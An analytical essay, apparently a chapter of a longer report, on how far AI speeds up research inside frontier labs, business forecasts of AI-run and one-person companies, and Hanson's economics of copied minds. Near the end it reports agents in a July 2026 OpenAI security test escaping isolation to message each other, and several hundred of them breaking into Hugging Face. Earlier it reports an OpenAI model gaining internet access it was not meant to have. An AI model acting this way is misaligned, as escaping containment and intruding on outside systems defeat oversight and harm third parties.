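Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) estimates that Claude, supervised by people, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimates depend on ratings by the company's own models. The headline of Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) puts "leads" in quotation marks, with some reason, because leading a share of the work is different from speeding it up. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the research would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

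Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, and that its typical engineer was contributing eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company admits that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their value.

Anthropic's experiments are more informative about what AI can do alone. The company regularly asks new models to make a small AI training program run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In another experiment, AI agents studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it, using 800 combined hours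 of work and about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and how to score the answers, and the agents' method did not work as well on full-sized models.

The speedup of the whole laboratory is harder to measure. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research employees how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR cited its own research showing that people are bad at answering such questions.

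*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, disputes how Anthropic converts faster staff into faster progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times the one it observed, or about 40x. Redwood guesses that 5x would be enough, and its reading of the AI Futures Model gives about 8x. If Redwood is right about the conversion and the employees are right about their productivity, AI progress at Anthropic would already be close to twice as fast.

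In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its AI research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In the story, Agent-1 has doubled the speed of OpenBrain's research by January 2027, so on this estimate Anthropic was not far behind OpenBrain.

Outsiders have had difficulty checking how much AI speeds up research at AI developers. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping its competitors. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. Anthropic now plans to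 let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors.

In October, Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. AI was automating some of the work, but people remained involved. At the end of November, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

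The two statements can both be true, because AI could help a laboratory finish more versions of a model without making the underlying research much faster. Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, and that Kavukcuoglu did not say the process ran by itself. The company also had reasons to be cautious in a safety report, where acceleration counts as a risk, and enthusiastic in an interview about its new products.

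AI can speed up a laboratory's research without being able to replace its staff. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which the research group gave six models tasks from its own work. The models included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This is some evidence that automated researchers don't exist yet, although Epoch studies AI and doesn't build it. But METR has criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it can do all of the work.

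### Can the staff still stop?

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company aimed to build an AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. The second date is close to the AI Futures Project's estimates for an automated coder, though an automated researcher would also need good judgement.

From September 20 to October 1, 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of its research models gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

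People at OpenAI could still stop the work, and they did so for 11 days while competitors were close behind. OpenBrain's leaders face a harder choice in the story, because they have only circumstantial evidence, their company depends on Agent-4 for research and security, and a pause could last months. OpenAI's stop is therefore more reassuring about whether the controls work than about whether a company would give up its lead.

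### What "Plan A" would change

The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), would take much of that choice away from the companies. It is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said he thinks people would more likely than not lose control of AI if the present race continued.

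Under the agreement described in Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), both countries control the supply of new AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of the existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. Private companies still train and sell AI, but only up to a capability limit that the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it at about the level of the greatest human experts and use AI at that level to work on alignment. AI still does most of the research, but no company can use it to race ahead, and people have years to check the results.

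Under the plan, the delay shouldn't last much longer, because treaties tend to break down and better technology will eventually make dangerous AI possible on a few hidden computers. A country could also train AI secretly on the missing 1.5% of chips, though the group calculates that the country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Around 2040, once people are very confident that the AI is aligned, governments give it the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while human leaders continue to make everyday policy.

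Alexander admits that the story assumes an American government that makes only good decisions. Other countries still have to behave believably, and the AI Futures Project thinks China would plausibly agree, since it shares some of America's worries about AI, is behind in the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. A reader of *AI 2040* objected that if politicians came to believe superintelligence was near and very dangerous, they would probably take over the AI companies instead of leaving them in private hands. The slower ending of *AI 2027* includes a partial takeover, in which the president shuts down the advanced AI projects of OpenBrain's five closest American rivals, sells OpenBrain most of their computing power, and puts company leaders and officials jointly in charge.

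## What do businesses themselves predict?

OpenBrain is fictional, but real technology companies and consultants also predict that businesses will hand much of their work to AI, and most of them look forward to it. These predictions are partly advertising, because the companies and consultants sell the software or advice that such businesses would need. The predictions still matter because some of these companies are building what they describe.

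### Companies whose staff direct AI agents

In July 2024 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, showed its employees five levels for tracking its progress. *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (Axios, 2024) lists them as chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems as well as people do, agents that take actions, "innovators" that help with invention, and AI that can do the work of an organisation. OpenAI placed itself on the first level and close to the second, according to a Bloomberg article reprinted by TechCentral. OpenAI called the scale a work in progress.

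The levels measure what AI can do rather than how much a company lets it do, and they do not specify whether a person would still direct the organisation.

Microsoft, which sells office software and AI agents that work inside it, is more specific about people's role. Its *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (April 2025) introduced the "frontier firm", which a company becomes in three phases. First, AI helps people do the same work faster. Next, agents join teams as "digital colleagues" and do particular tasks, such as drawing up a marketing plan. Finally, people set the direction for agents that run entire processes, and check in when necessary. In a supply chain department, for example, agents would handle the logistics while people dealt with exceptions and managed relationships with suppliers. These phases correspond to handover stages 1, 2 and roughly 3 to 4. Microsoft expects many companies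 to be in all three phases at once.

Microsoft predicted that every organisation would be on its way to becoming a "frontier firm" within two to five years, but that the full transformation would take decades. Of the 9,037 business leaders it surveyed, 844 worked at companies that already qualified, and 71% of those 844 said their company was thriving, compared with 39% of workers worldwide. This evidence is weak because it compares leaders with ordinary employees, and because Microsoft selected the companies partly for their belief that agents were the key to getting a return on AI. The leaders' plans are more informative, with 45% considering keeping their headcount and adding AI as extra labour, and 33% considering using AI to reduce headcount.

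A year later, Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) reported 15-fold growth in active agents on the company's platform. An agent counted as active if somebody used it at least once in four weeks, so the figure shows how widely people were trying agents but very little about how much work they had handed over.

Replit makes software that builds applications from plain-English requests. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, predicts that every company in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, will be "self-driving" by the end of 2030. *The Rise of the Self-Driving Company* (Masad, 2026) describes a company in which people set the goals, exercise judgement and remain accountable, while AI agents do the work under rules about when they must ask for approval. Replit also used the essay to launch a product, Replit for Business.

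Masad starts from the economist Ronald Coase's 1937 argument that firms exist because organising work inside a company is often cheaper than buying each piece of it on the market. But a company still has to pay for coordination through managers, meetings and reports, and Masad expects AI to do much of it. In Platformer's interview *Replit's CEO on building a company that can run itself*, he called a chief executive "a kind of glorified router" who passes information from one person to another. At Replit, a bot that searches the company's documents, databases and code now answers many of the questions that used to go through managers.

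AI could also make it cheaper to buy from outsiders, and by Coase's reasoning companies would then shrink. Masad expects companies to become smaller and more numerous. His essay describes employees who feel promoted rather than replaced, but he told Platformer he was "100% sure" that companies would lay people off. He thought there would be more jobs overall, and called it cruel to tell workers in their fifties to retrain.

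In November 2026 Replit (2026) began selling Missions, in which a customer sets a goal, a budget and some limits, and a group of agents carries out the work. In Replit's own test, agents with a $3,000 budget took two days to build a system for monitoring its applications. Replit also suggests using a mission to win a company's first ten paying business customers. The customer defines success, such as a signed annual contract, and the agents work out which industries and buyers to pursue, which is already part of a small company's strategy.

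Masad already considers Replit a self-driving company, and he expects it to have more employees in three years. By his definition, the whole Fortune 500 could become self-driving and keep most of its staff. He sets no threshold for checking the forecast at the end of 2030.

### A company with no employees

The Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises large companies, has described what might come after the frontier firm. In *Why CEOs Need to Prepare for AI-Only Rivals* (2025), Lukic, Kataeva and colleagues imagine a company run by an AI chief executive. A "lead agent" heads each department, such as marketing or operations. It gives tasks to more specialised agents and adds or removes copies of them as the workload changes. The consultants don't know whether such firms will appear in five years or 15, and in October 2025 they knew of none.

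In one scenario, the reader is an insurance executive on the morning an AI-only insurer launches. The new insurer settles claims in minutes and charges 50% less, and the executive's company loses much of its stock market value within hours.

A saving of 50% would be hard to achieve just by removing people. Suppose an insurer spends $70 of every $100 in premiums on claims and $30 on everything else. Even if AI cut the $30 to nothing, premiums could fall by only 30%. To halve them, the insurer would also have to pay out $20 less in claims, perhaps by catching fraud, choosing safer customers, or refusing claims it ought to pay.

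For other work the savings could be larger. Lukic and colleagues put the price of Devin, an AI programmer, at $9 an hour, against $30 to $75 for a human programmer, though an hour of Devin's work may be worth less than an hour of a person's. They also expect an AI-only firm to change strategy every week instead of every year, because the chief executive's decisions would take effect everywhere at once "with perfect alignment and zero resistance".

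This would help only if the decisions were good. At an ordinary insurer, someone in the claims department might object that a new rule was illegal. Agents that never resist are poor checks on their chief executive. The consultants themselves list catastrophic misalignment among the risks of AI-only firms, so they can't assume perfect alignment.

### The obstacles, and BCG's advice

BCG lists several technical obstacles. An AI-only firm would need agents that can reason through long chains of decisions, such as which customers to approach, when to approach them and when to give up. Lead agents would have to settle disagreements between other agents. The firm would also need a reliable memory for years of customer and legal records, and its agents would have to deal with telephones, payment systems and tax offices.

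The article is optimistic about this, partly because of its claim that AI models could work alone for just over an hour in May 2025 and for more than 30 hours by September. But it also credits an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, with seven hours. The first figure probably measures how long a task would take a person, while the others measure how long the AI kept running, so the improvement was smaller than it looks.

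Physical work is harder to automate. Amazon has about 750,000 robots, which help with roughly 75% of its orders, but people still do the jobs that need dexterity or quick adjustments. BCG therefore expects AI-only firms to appear first in software, algorithmic trading and digital marketing. Elsewhere, AI might make the decisions while people or robots carry them out, as at the parts supplier whose machinists get an AI manager. Customers might boycott AI-only firms, particularly in healthcare and finance. No country recognises an AI as a legal person that could sign contracts or take on a director's duties.

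Lukic and colleagues advise existing companies to redesign whole processes around agents. For example, finding and contacting potential customers takes about 70% of a sales representative's time, so agents could do that and leave people to close the deals. They also suggest that a company could start a separate, mostly automated business and expand it gradually.

Second, the consultants advise companies to look for work that becomes more valuable as AI gets cheaper. If AI produces many ideas, somebody has to pick the good ones. Customers may also pay extra for a human therapist or a dress by a human designer. The consultants warn that these advantages may not last.

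Their last suggestion is to work for the AI-only firms. The parts supplier could make housings that an AI-only company designs and sells. An old insurance company could guarantee the policies of an AI-only rival whose customers doubt that it will pay. The older company could profit from this, but it would also help its rival overcome the public distrust that BCG counts as an obstacle.

BCG stands to gain if its article alarms executives, because it sells them advice and becoming "AI-first" is the sort of project they hire consultants for. However, the article also discusses at length why AI-only firms may be slow to arrive, and it ends with the question of whether society should want them at all.

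### One person and a billion dollars

A smaller company could get close to the same result by never hiring anyone. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian in an interview that he and other technology executives had a betting pool on the year the first one-person billion-dollar company would appear. As Confino (2024) reports in *Could AI create a one-person unicorn?*, Altman thought this would have been unimaginable without AI "and now will happen". In a longer quotation that Armstrong published, he said he expected ten-person companies to reach that value first.

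In October 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen guessed that billion-dollar companies run by two or three people with AI were about two and a half years away. He had previously thought it would take one year, but had become more pessimistic about the people, not the AI. Altman agreed but thought the AI could do it sooner, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). At Anthropic's 2026 developer conference, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the first one-person billion-dollar company could appear before the end of the year, according to Eastern Eye. In August 2026 Altman predicted a great boom in people starting smaller businesses, according to Kelly's *We are about to see the greatest boom* (2026).

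Very small companies could be worth a lot even before modern AI. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion in 2012. Markus Frind was the only employee of the dating site Plenty of Fish in 2008, when it made $10 million in profit, though it had about 75 by the time he sold it in 2015. Both companies made consumer software, which a company can build once and offer to millions of people. Investors who spoke to Confino expected the first one-person unicorn (a startup worth at least $1 billion) to make consumer software too. One of them, James Currier, preferred a team of three, because people who work alone get lonely and make bad decisions.

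A "one-person company" has one employee, but other people may also do its work. The founder of the parts supplier could move her 99 employees to a contractor and buy the housings from it. She would then have a one-person company, although the same machinists would still make the housings. Dan Sutera, another entrepreneur in Confino's article, would qualify the achievement of any founder who reached the billion by hiring contractors. But even a founder with no contractors would depend on the staff of an AI developer, a data centre and a payments company.

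A startup can also be called a "billion-dollar" company while it still has few customers. If an investor pays $10 million for 1% of the startup, it is worth $1 billion on paper, and that price reflects what the investor hopes it will earn.

### Why does a person stay in charge?

| Prediction | What AI does | What people keep | Furthest handover stage | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fifth level (2024) | Can do an organisation's work | Not specified | Not specified | No date |
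| Microsoft's frontier firm (2025) | Runs entire processes | Direction and exceptions | 3 to 4 | Every organisation on its way by 2027–2030 |
| BCG's AI-only firm (2025) | All the work, management and strategy | Founders set the mission and sign | Between 4 and 5 | Perhaps 5 or 15 years |
| Altman's AI chief executive (2025) | Runs all of OpenAI | Possibly the public role | 5 | "Someday" |
| Replit's self-driving company (2026) | Carries out and coordinates work | Goals, judgement and accountability | 4 | Fortune 500 by the end of 2030 |
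| One-person billion-dollar company (2024–2026) | Most of what employees would do | The founder's decisions | 4 | Amodei: by the end of 2026 |

Altman is the exception in this table, and he later changed his mind. He told Cowen it would be "shame on me" if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive. When Cowen suggested handing over only parts of the company, Altman answered, "No, the whole thing." He expected AI to be mostly running one of OpenAI's larger divisions within a few years. According to The Next Web's *Eight months ago Altman wanted an AI CEO*, he said eight months after the podcast came out that the world wants to know which person is responsible for a company's decisions and doesn't really want an AI chief executive.

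The law gives the other firms a practical reason to keep a person at the top, because it requires a person's signature. Microsoft also cites the economist Daniel Susskind, who thinks human work will persist where people and AI do better together, where customers prefer a person, and where a decision needs moral judgement. There is probably a commercial reason too, since executives decide whether to buy these products and few would want one that made executives unnecessary.

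For most of these purposes, a founder who defines the mission once and then signs whatever the AI recommends, as at stage 5, would be enough. Microsoft comes closest to addressing this with its "human-agent ratio". An employee who supervises too many agents can no longer judge their work properly. Yet each extra agent per supervisor saves money, so a company under pressure from competitors has a reason to exceed the safe number.

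### What if nobody works there?

Jerry Davis, a professor of business and sociology at the University of Michigan, wrote *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees* (2026) for the business school IMD. He considers a company without even the founder, and compares this "algorithmic corporation" to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper clip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns the whole planet into paper clips because it has no other goal. Davis's company would pursue shareholder value in the same way.

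Davis thinks most of the parts already exist. The delivery company DoorDash has 23,700 employees and uses software to manage eight million drivers who are not employees. Ride-hailing companies can offer two drivers in the same car park different pay for the same trip. Some American nurses bid against each other for hospital shifts through an app, and the lowest bid wins. People laughed at Davis in 2016 when he imagined a similar auction for shop workers.

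Prices can work the same way. In one study Davis cites, 40 volunteers ordered identical groceries from the same shops at the same time through Instacart, and the app charged them different prices. Instacart described the differences as short-term, randomised tests. Davis expects AI agents to go further, finding the highest price each customer will pay and the lowest wage each worker will accept, so a worker who was behind on her bills might get a lower offer.

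Employees can restrain a company. A manager might refuse to cut the pay of someone in trouble, or leak the plan to a newspaper. A company with no employees would lose that restraint. But Davis's examples come from companies with thousands of employees, who did not prevent these practices. The examples therefore better support the claim that software makes ruthless business easier than the claim that employees stop it.

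Davis believes governments can prevent the worst of this. Labour law could treat anyone who meets certain minimum standards as an employee with basic rights. Competition and consumer law could limit how much prices vary between customers. Company law could make owners and directors identify themselves, so that software could not fill either role. The company law remedy looks the weakest, because American states compete to attract companies with lenient rules. Davis quotes a legal scholar who thinks this competition makes algorithmic control of companies virtually impossible to regulate. Wage and price rules are easier to apply because a government can enforce them where the workers and customers live.

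### What the predictions leave out

The firms say much less about where customers would get their money. The insurer in BCG's scenario halves its premiums, but a former claims adjuster would still need an income to pay them. Lukic and colleagues do mention job losses and inequality, then observe that competition between companies and countries may bring about AI-only firms anyway.

They also pay little attention to ownership. Startups often give early employees shares, partly because they can't afford high salaries. A founder who never hires anyone has no reason to do this, so the billion dollars would belong to her and her investors.

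It is also unclear how a company would go back to using people. In Microsoft's 2026 survey, 43% of the most advanced AI users said they deliberately did some work without AI to keep their skills sharp, compared with 30% of other users. An AI-only insurer would have no staff to keep in practice, so if a regulator ordered it to switch off its agents, nobody at the company would know how to settle a claim.

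## What would a company staffed by copied minds look like?

BCG's AI-only firm adds and removes copies of its agents as its workload changes. The economist Robin Hanson's earlier book, *The Age of Em* (2016), is about what such copying would do to companies. The workers in the book are brain emulations, or ems. To make one, engineers scan a person's brain and run a model with the same connections on a fast computer. The em has that person's skills, memories and habits, but it can be in many places at once and run at different speeds.

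Hanson assumes that ems become cheap within about a century, and that brains remain too complicated to redesign beyond small adjustments. He also assumes competitive markets with little regulation. He works out the rest using mostly standard economics and social science.

### Why copying lowers wages

Suppose an em accountant earns $100 an hour and the computer she runs on costs $10 an hour. Anyone with permission to copy her can rent another computer, start a second accountant and make $90 an hour. Others do the same, and the growing supply of accountants pushes the wage down. Hanson expects almost all wages to end up at no more than about four times the running cost, or about $40 an hour in this example. High pay attracts people into accountancy today too, but they need years of training, and few of them are outstanding.

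Restrepo's limit on human wages follows from the same reasoning, with an em in place of an AI program. But Hanson expects people to stop earning wages altogether, because ems are similar enough to people to compete for nearly every job.

If a firm can hire any number of copies of the best accountant, it has little reason to hire the second best. In the book, most wages go to about 1,000 clans, each made up of all the copies of one person. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, Hanson said most ems would be copies of the "best few hundred humans".

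Ems could also change the order in which a company replaces its staff. In Drago and Laine's pyramid, AI replaces the most junior staff first. Hanson expects the first people scanned to be at the peak of their careers, so a company could replace its senior engineers as early as its trainees.

### Inside an em company

Copying spreads the cost of training. If it costs $1 million to train an em engineer and the company runs 10,000 copies of her, the training costs $100 per copy. Companies can also copy a whole team that works well together.

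Short-lived copies called spurs do most of the work. An em clerk at the parts supplier might make 20 copies of herself in the morning. Each spends about an hour preparing a quotation, then ends or retires to a slower, cheaper life. An ordinary em who works 12 hours a day still needs a computer while she rests, so using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three. But the clerk learns nothing from the 20 quotations. Hanson thinks ems would see the end of a spur as forgetting an hour, not as dying.

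Spurs can also keep secrets. If a bank wants to check the supplier's confidential orders before lending to it, a spur of the loan officer could read them, send out a single "yes" or "no", and end.

Managers run faster than their staff. A manager running at eight times her team's speed has eight hours to think about each hour of their work. She needs about as much computing power as eight managers running at the team's speed, so the company doesn't save on hardware. But one person knows about all the work, and she doesn't have to hold meetings with seven others.

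Hanson expects em companies to be larger and better managed than today's, with narrower jobs, bigger market shares and lower markups. Clans invest in the companies that employ their members, which gives the two sides more reason to trust each other.

### Monthly growth and retired humans

The world economy now doubles about every 15 years, according to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of Hanson's book. Hanson assumes that the em economy doubles every month, which would make it grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Factories in the em economy can make the computers that workers run on, while today's factories can make more machines but not more workers to run them.

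Hanson bases his estimate partly on 3D printers, which can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long to make, a printer could reproduce itself in about five weeks. He also notes that growth sped up enormously when farming replaced foraging and again when industry replaced farming, and he assumes the next jump will be similar in size.

Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, called this the book's "single craziest claim" in a review for Econlib (2016). Caplan expects zoning rules, shortages of natural resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks to slow growth, and would be amazed if ems even doubled the growth rate. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that people could have used the same argument to rule out earlier jumps in growth. He thinks some city or country would eventually remove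 the obstacles, because doing so might let it quickly dominate the world.

That is a reason to expect faster growth, but it doesn't support a doubling time of one month. Two earlier jumps are very little data, and a printer that copies itself still needs mines, power stations and chip factories that grow as fast as it does. Most of what Hanson says about companies would still hold if the economy doubled every five years.

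A reader of Caplan's review asked what ems would produce, and for whom. Hanson answered that they would mostly produce what ems need to exist, such as computers, energy and cooling. This resembles Alexander's loop of mining robots and steel, except that the workers are also the customers and have wages to spend. Whether such an economy serves anyone depends on whether ems' lives matter. Hanson counts ems among our descendants, but Caplan doesn't.

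Ordinary humans live outside the em cities on income from their investments. They start out owning everything, so as a group they get richer quickly even while their share of the world's wealth falls. Anyone without assets would need insurance or charity. Hanson offers no guarantee that the ems wouldn't take the humans' property. He expects the era to last only a year or two, though a typical em, running 1,000 times as fast as a human, would experience it as one or two thousand years.

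### Would the copies be slaves?

Caplan's other main objection is that ems wouldn't behave like ordinary people. If employers can choose whom to copy, he expects them to choose humble workaholics who serve without complaint. They could also threaten ems with pain, and an em might not be able to quit as a free worker would. In a follow-up for Econlib, he added that an employer could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives, see what they achieved, and then demand the same from every other copy.

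Hanson replied that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine physical work. He thinks the best comparison for ems is the few hundred most productive people alive today, who aren't motivated by torture. Enslaving ems would also bring little profit, since free ems would cost hardly more than the computers they run on. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he pointed out that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people to be copied would have to expect decent treatment before agreeing to it, unless someone killed them for their scans. Caplan's best counterexample was Stalin's nuclear scientists, who did highly creative work in fear of execution.

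Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book. Caplan judged them 80% wrong, but Hanson, using Caplan's own list of errors, counted 63%. Caplan is right that selection matters. A market that picks 1,000 people out of billions can find very unusual ones, so evidence about ordinary workers is a poor guide to them. But a company that wants initiative has a reason not to pick the most docile people. If Caplan is right about docility, an em company would also lose the restraint that Davis values in human employees.

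### Copies that act as one organism

Carl Shulman, who later questioned Critch's story, thought copies might cooperate far more closely than employees do. His 2010 paper, *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes "superorganisms", groups of related brain emulations whose members are willing to be deleted for the group's shared aims.

The group could save an em's state when she is most alert, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman estimates that this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. The group could also try different training methods on thousands of copies, keep the best result and delete the rest.

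Deletion would also help keep the copies loyal. The group could test one saved em thoroughly, run as many copies of her as it needed, and replace each copy before experience changed her aims. When wages barely cover the cost of computing, even a modest advantage might let superorganisms outbid ems who insist on surviving. Shulman therefore expects superorganisms to dominate an unregulated market.

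Hanson disagreed in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He thinks property and contracts could achieve most of the same gains, because an em could agree before being copied that her life will end when she can no longer pay for it. A company that keeps returning to the same saved em also loses what the copies learn. If one copy becomes good at sales and another at engineering, there may be no way to combine their skills in one em. Hanson expects shared values to make organisations somewhat larger, but not to unite a whole economy.

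### What carries over to AI software

Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Hanson assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when brain emulations ("ems") arrived, but AI software has advanced much faster than he expected. *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, a post on Caplan's blog Bet On It, argues that ems and general AI would differ only modestly anyway, because employers would copy robot-like people.

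The argument about wages also applies to AI software, because it depends on cheap copying rather than on brain emulation. The advantage of training one worker and running thousands of copies carries over too. AI agents that start up for one task and stop when they finish it already resemble spurs. Shulman also meant his argument to apply to AI software, and presented it that way at an Oxford seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010).

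Hanson's predictions about ems' religion, romance and retirement depend on human psychology, so they don't apply to AI workers. His idea of clans applies only in part. The nearest equivalent to a clan is all the copies of one AI model, but a clan earns wages and buys shares, whereas a model's earnings go to the companies that sell and use it. In an economy of AI workers, the workers therefore wouldn't be customers, as Hanson's ems are, unless people gave them money of their own.

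### A chief executive copied throughout the firm

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applies the idea of copied minds to AI software in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). He imagines AI that can do nearly anything a person can, and says he is 25% sure that his account is roughly right.

Patel's example is Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who can't personally oversee about 200,000 employees. Copies of an "AI Sundar" could, and they would also replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every code change and answer every customer. He thinks this would largely remove the problem of employees who pursue their own interests or lack the judgement to see what matters.

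He adds two ideas to Hanson's, merging and distillation. With merging, a central "mega-Sundar" would learn from everything its copies saw, so a complaint that one copy heard could change the whole company's strategy. If merging worked, it would answer Hanson's objection to Shulman. Distillation means training a smaller, cheaper model to reproduce part of what a larger one can do. Mega-Sundar would send out distilled specialists, such as one that knows every component of a data centre, and later absorb what they had learned.

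The company would then devote the most computing power to its most important decisions. Patel thinks it might make sense for Google to spend $100 billion a year running mega-Sundar, which could simulate how regulators would respond to an acquisition before Google attempted it.

A successful AI firm could also reproduce by copying its workers and culture. Patel borrows this point from the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that today's excellent companies don't take over every industry because nobody can copy their people and culture.

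Copying an executive also copies the executive's mistakes. If 30,000 human managers receive a bad order, some will probably notice, but 30,000 copies of the same mind are likely to miss the same things. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, make this point about whole economies, where mistakes by copies of one agent don't cancel out. They compare this problem to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

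In a model by the economists Ely and Szentes, machines can make either goods for people or more machines. If some machines copy themselves too readily and nobody can reliably tell them from the rest, those machines take over until AI produces only AI and people consume nothing. The production web scenario ends the same way, but this model doesn't require companies to make deals with one another.

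### Would one firm take over everything?

Ronald Coase's theory, which Masad uses to predict smaller companies, can also predict enormous ones. If copies can coordinate inside a firm at almost no cost, it has less reason to buy from others. Patel expects much larger firms but doubts that a single one would absorb the economy. A firm needs profits and losses to show whether its plans work. If the parts supplier made its own steel, computers and electricity, and had no rivals, it would have few outside prices to compare with its own costs to find waste.

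Hadfield and Koh point out that many of the usual limits on firm size come from human nature. People can't pass on everything they know, and most would rather not work. AI agents could share information almost instantly, and an improvement to one could spread to all. If skills learned in one industry also helped in others, an economy of many specialised firms might suddenly become one with a few giant firms. Hadfield and Koh treat these as open questions and add that a large firm would not necessarily have the power to overcharge its customers.

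Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, turn the question into a formula. In their example, the output of each worker in a firm of m workers is

L × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(y−1)

Here L is the workers' competence at their tasks and y is how well they coordinate. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows, and φ sets its size. The last term is the cost of coordination, which keeps rising with firm size if y is below 1. Output per worker is highest when

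m = φ/(1−y) − 1

With φ at 1.75, as in the example, the best size depends on coordination as follows:

| Coordination (y) | Best number of AI copies |
|---|---|
| 0.78, the average for people in the example | 7 |
| 0.90 | 16 or 17 |
| 0.95 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| Above 1 | No limit |

Imas and colleagues chose the numbers behind the figure of seven as an illustration, not a forecast. By the same formula, a firm of average people would also stop at seven, while the parts supplier has 100. L doesn't appear in the second formula, so making every copy a better engineer raises output but leaves the best size unchanged. Only better coordination makes the firm grow, and when coordination rises above 1, a single giant AI firm takes over any sufficiently large market. In smaller markets, firms that employ people can survive. As the copies improve further, the giant can shrink, because fewer copies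 can supply all that customers want.

The example also shows a weakness of copying one mind. Suppose a programmer scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. The work needs both skills, so the formula for competence gives more weight to the weaker one. Each person scores 1.8 alone, but together they score 5. An AI that scored 3 at both skills would beat either person but lose to the pair. But the model has only one type of AI, and Patel's distilled specialists could combine their strengths as the pair does.

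Steady progress in AI could eliminate jobs gradually or all at once. In one version of the example, AI gets better at the tasks, and a mixed firm slowly replaces its human specialists. In another, AI gets better at coordinating, and all 12 specialists keep their jobs until y reaches about 0.85. At that point AI-only firms become cheaper, and all 12 lose their jobs together.

AI agents still coordinate badly, according to evidence collected by Imas and colleagues. In tests from 2025, teams of agents failed 41% to 87% of their tasks, often because they lost information when passing work to each other. Those systems are now old, but in September 2026 OpenAI's Noam Brown still credited coordination between agents with less than 10% of recent breakthroughs, and attributed the rest to single agents working for longer.

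Agents can organise themselves without being asked, though. During a security test in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages. They sent around 70,000 messages, many based on a shared false belief about how the test was scored. About 700 agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

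## Can a company own itself?

Patel's AI-run Google would have no human staff, but it would still have shareholders. Some novelists, programmers and lawyers have imagined companies without owners. People usually say such a company owns itself, though more accurately, nobody owns it. It has no residual claimant, in Fama and Jensen's terms, and its software decides what to do with the profits.

### Four stories

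In Philip K. Dick's short story *Autofac* (1955), a network of automatic factories supplies people during a world war. Five years later the war is over, but it has wiped out the knowledge of how to give the factories new instructions. Three men smash a delivery of food and household goods, and the truck unloads an identical one. When they write on a complaint form that the milk is "pizzled", a word they have made up, the factory finally sends a talking machine to investigate.

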